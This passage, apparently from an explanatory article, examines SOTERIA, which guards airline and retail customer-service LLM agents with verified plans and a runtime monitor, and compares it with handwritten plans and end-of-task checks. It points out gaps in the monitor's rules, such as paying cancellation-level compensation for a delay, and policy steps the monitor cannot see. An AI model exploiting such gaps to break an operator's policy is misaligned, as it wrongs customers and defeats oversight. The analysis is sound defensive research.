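In conversations, SOTERIA costs more than the alternatives because it writes a new plan after each customer message. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without safeguards. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43 cents.

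### Which parts of the system matter

To separate the effects, He and colleagues started with a plan alone and added the other parts one at a time. The table shows the results on the 50 airline tasks, giving the percentage of successful tasks and then the number of broken rules:

| System | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| With verification | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
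| With sub-plans too | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| With the monitor too | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

The monitor made by far the biggest difference. Verification removed only three violations for each model, since it can't stop an agent from departing from its plan. The experiment didn't include a monitor with an unverified plan, so it doesn't show how much Dafny adds once a monitor is in place. A builder with limited time should probably start with the monitor.

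Sub-plans helped mainly by making plans easier to verify. They shortened a typical plan from 11 stages to eight, and 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans. About half of the 65 passed on the first attempt. Long plans tended to break policy rules, and the language model often couldn't fix this by retrying because the plan needed a new design. With sub-plans, most of the remaining failures were syntax errors.

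### What the rules leave out

The monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so a score of 100% is roughly what we should expect if the software works. The score doesn't measure whether the rules match the airline's policy. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers checked them by hand, clause by clause, which took a few hours for each benchmark. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

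The published list of 24 airline rules still seems to have gaps that allow things the policy doesn't, like the missing effect in the van example. The airline pays $100 per passenger in compensation for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed, but neither links the amount to the reason. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay without breaking a rule. The full cancellation rule lets anyone with insurance cancel, whereas a longer version of the example plan in the same paper lets insured passengers cancel only for reasons of health or weather. The 24-hour rule accepts any earlier calculation of the booking's age, even one that has gone out of date, like the atom in PDDL.

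A rule can also be stricter than its purpose requires. If an agent reads the flight dates in the reservation and correctly concludes that the passenger hasn't flown, it still breaks the rule unless it calls the special tool. Some of the other systems' violations may therefore be skipped tool calls rather than wrongful cancellations.

Other parts of the policy aren't visible in tool calls. The airline policy reproduced in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" from the customer first. SOTERIA's list has no such rule, because its trace doesn't include the conversation. This omission is large, since *PolicyGuard* (2026), which also derives checks from the airline policy, reports that most of its checks concern procedures such as this confirmation, which a program can't check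 from a tool's inputs alone. The proportion depends on the policy. In the flight-booking test in *PROBE* (2026), fixed code can check 16 of the 20 policies, and the other four, including explicit confirmation, originally needed a language model's judgement.

How much enforcement helps depends on the model and on how often the gate is right. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built a different kind of gate from the τ²-bench airline policy. It raised a large model's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference to a smaller model that seldom broke the policy. In another test, the agent had to recognize from free text when a task was due. The smaller model did worse with the gate enforced than with no help, because the gate was often wrong.

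### Handwritten plans and a check at the end

Plans and checks can also be much simpler than SOTERIA's. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave agents plans written by hand for particular retail tasks, with no formal rules or proofs. In one plan, the agent is to identify the customer, load the order, look for a larger water bottle and a brighter lamp, and exchange only the items the customer finally confirms.

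Any extra text might change how a language model behaves, so the comparison group received the same number of words, taken from the store's policy and shuffled into nonsense. The study by He and colleagues had no such control. Across 265 matched pairs of attempts, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The gain was 13 points on the more complex tasks and two on the simpler ones. It also varied between models, and leaving out either of the two that benefited most widened the interval enough to include zero.

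This is less than most of the gains with SOTERIA, but the studies used different models, and these agents had no monitor. Their plans also stayed the same throughout the conversation, whereas SOTERIA's language model could write a new plan after each message.

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Xu and Chen added a check at the end of each task. The agent's own model read up to eight of the latest messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decided whether the task was complete without access to the database. On retail tasks, the check rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%), but also 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). In a small airline test, it again rejected 61% of the wrong results, but also seven of the 17 correct ones.

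The check cost less than a cent per task, and its value depends on how much harm a wrong result does. Under the study's assumptions, handwritten plans were worth more than the final check if accepting a wrong result cost $2, but less if it cost $200. That calculation doesn't include the cost of writing the plans or of dealing with correct results that the check rejects.

A final check can keep a company from treating a failed task as finished, but it can't take back a refund or restore a cancelled reservation. If an agent tries to cancel RES123 without checking for earlier flights, SOTERIA's monitor would block the cancellation. The final check could at best report the problem afterwards, if the last eight messages showed it.
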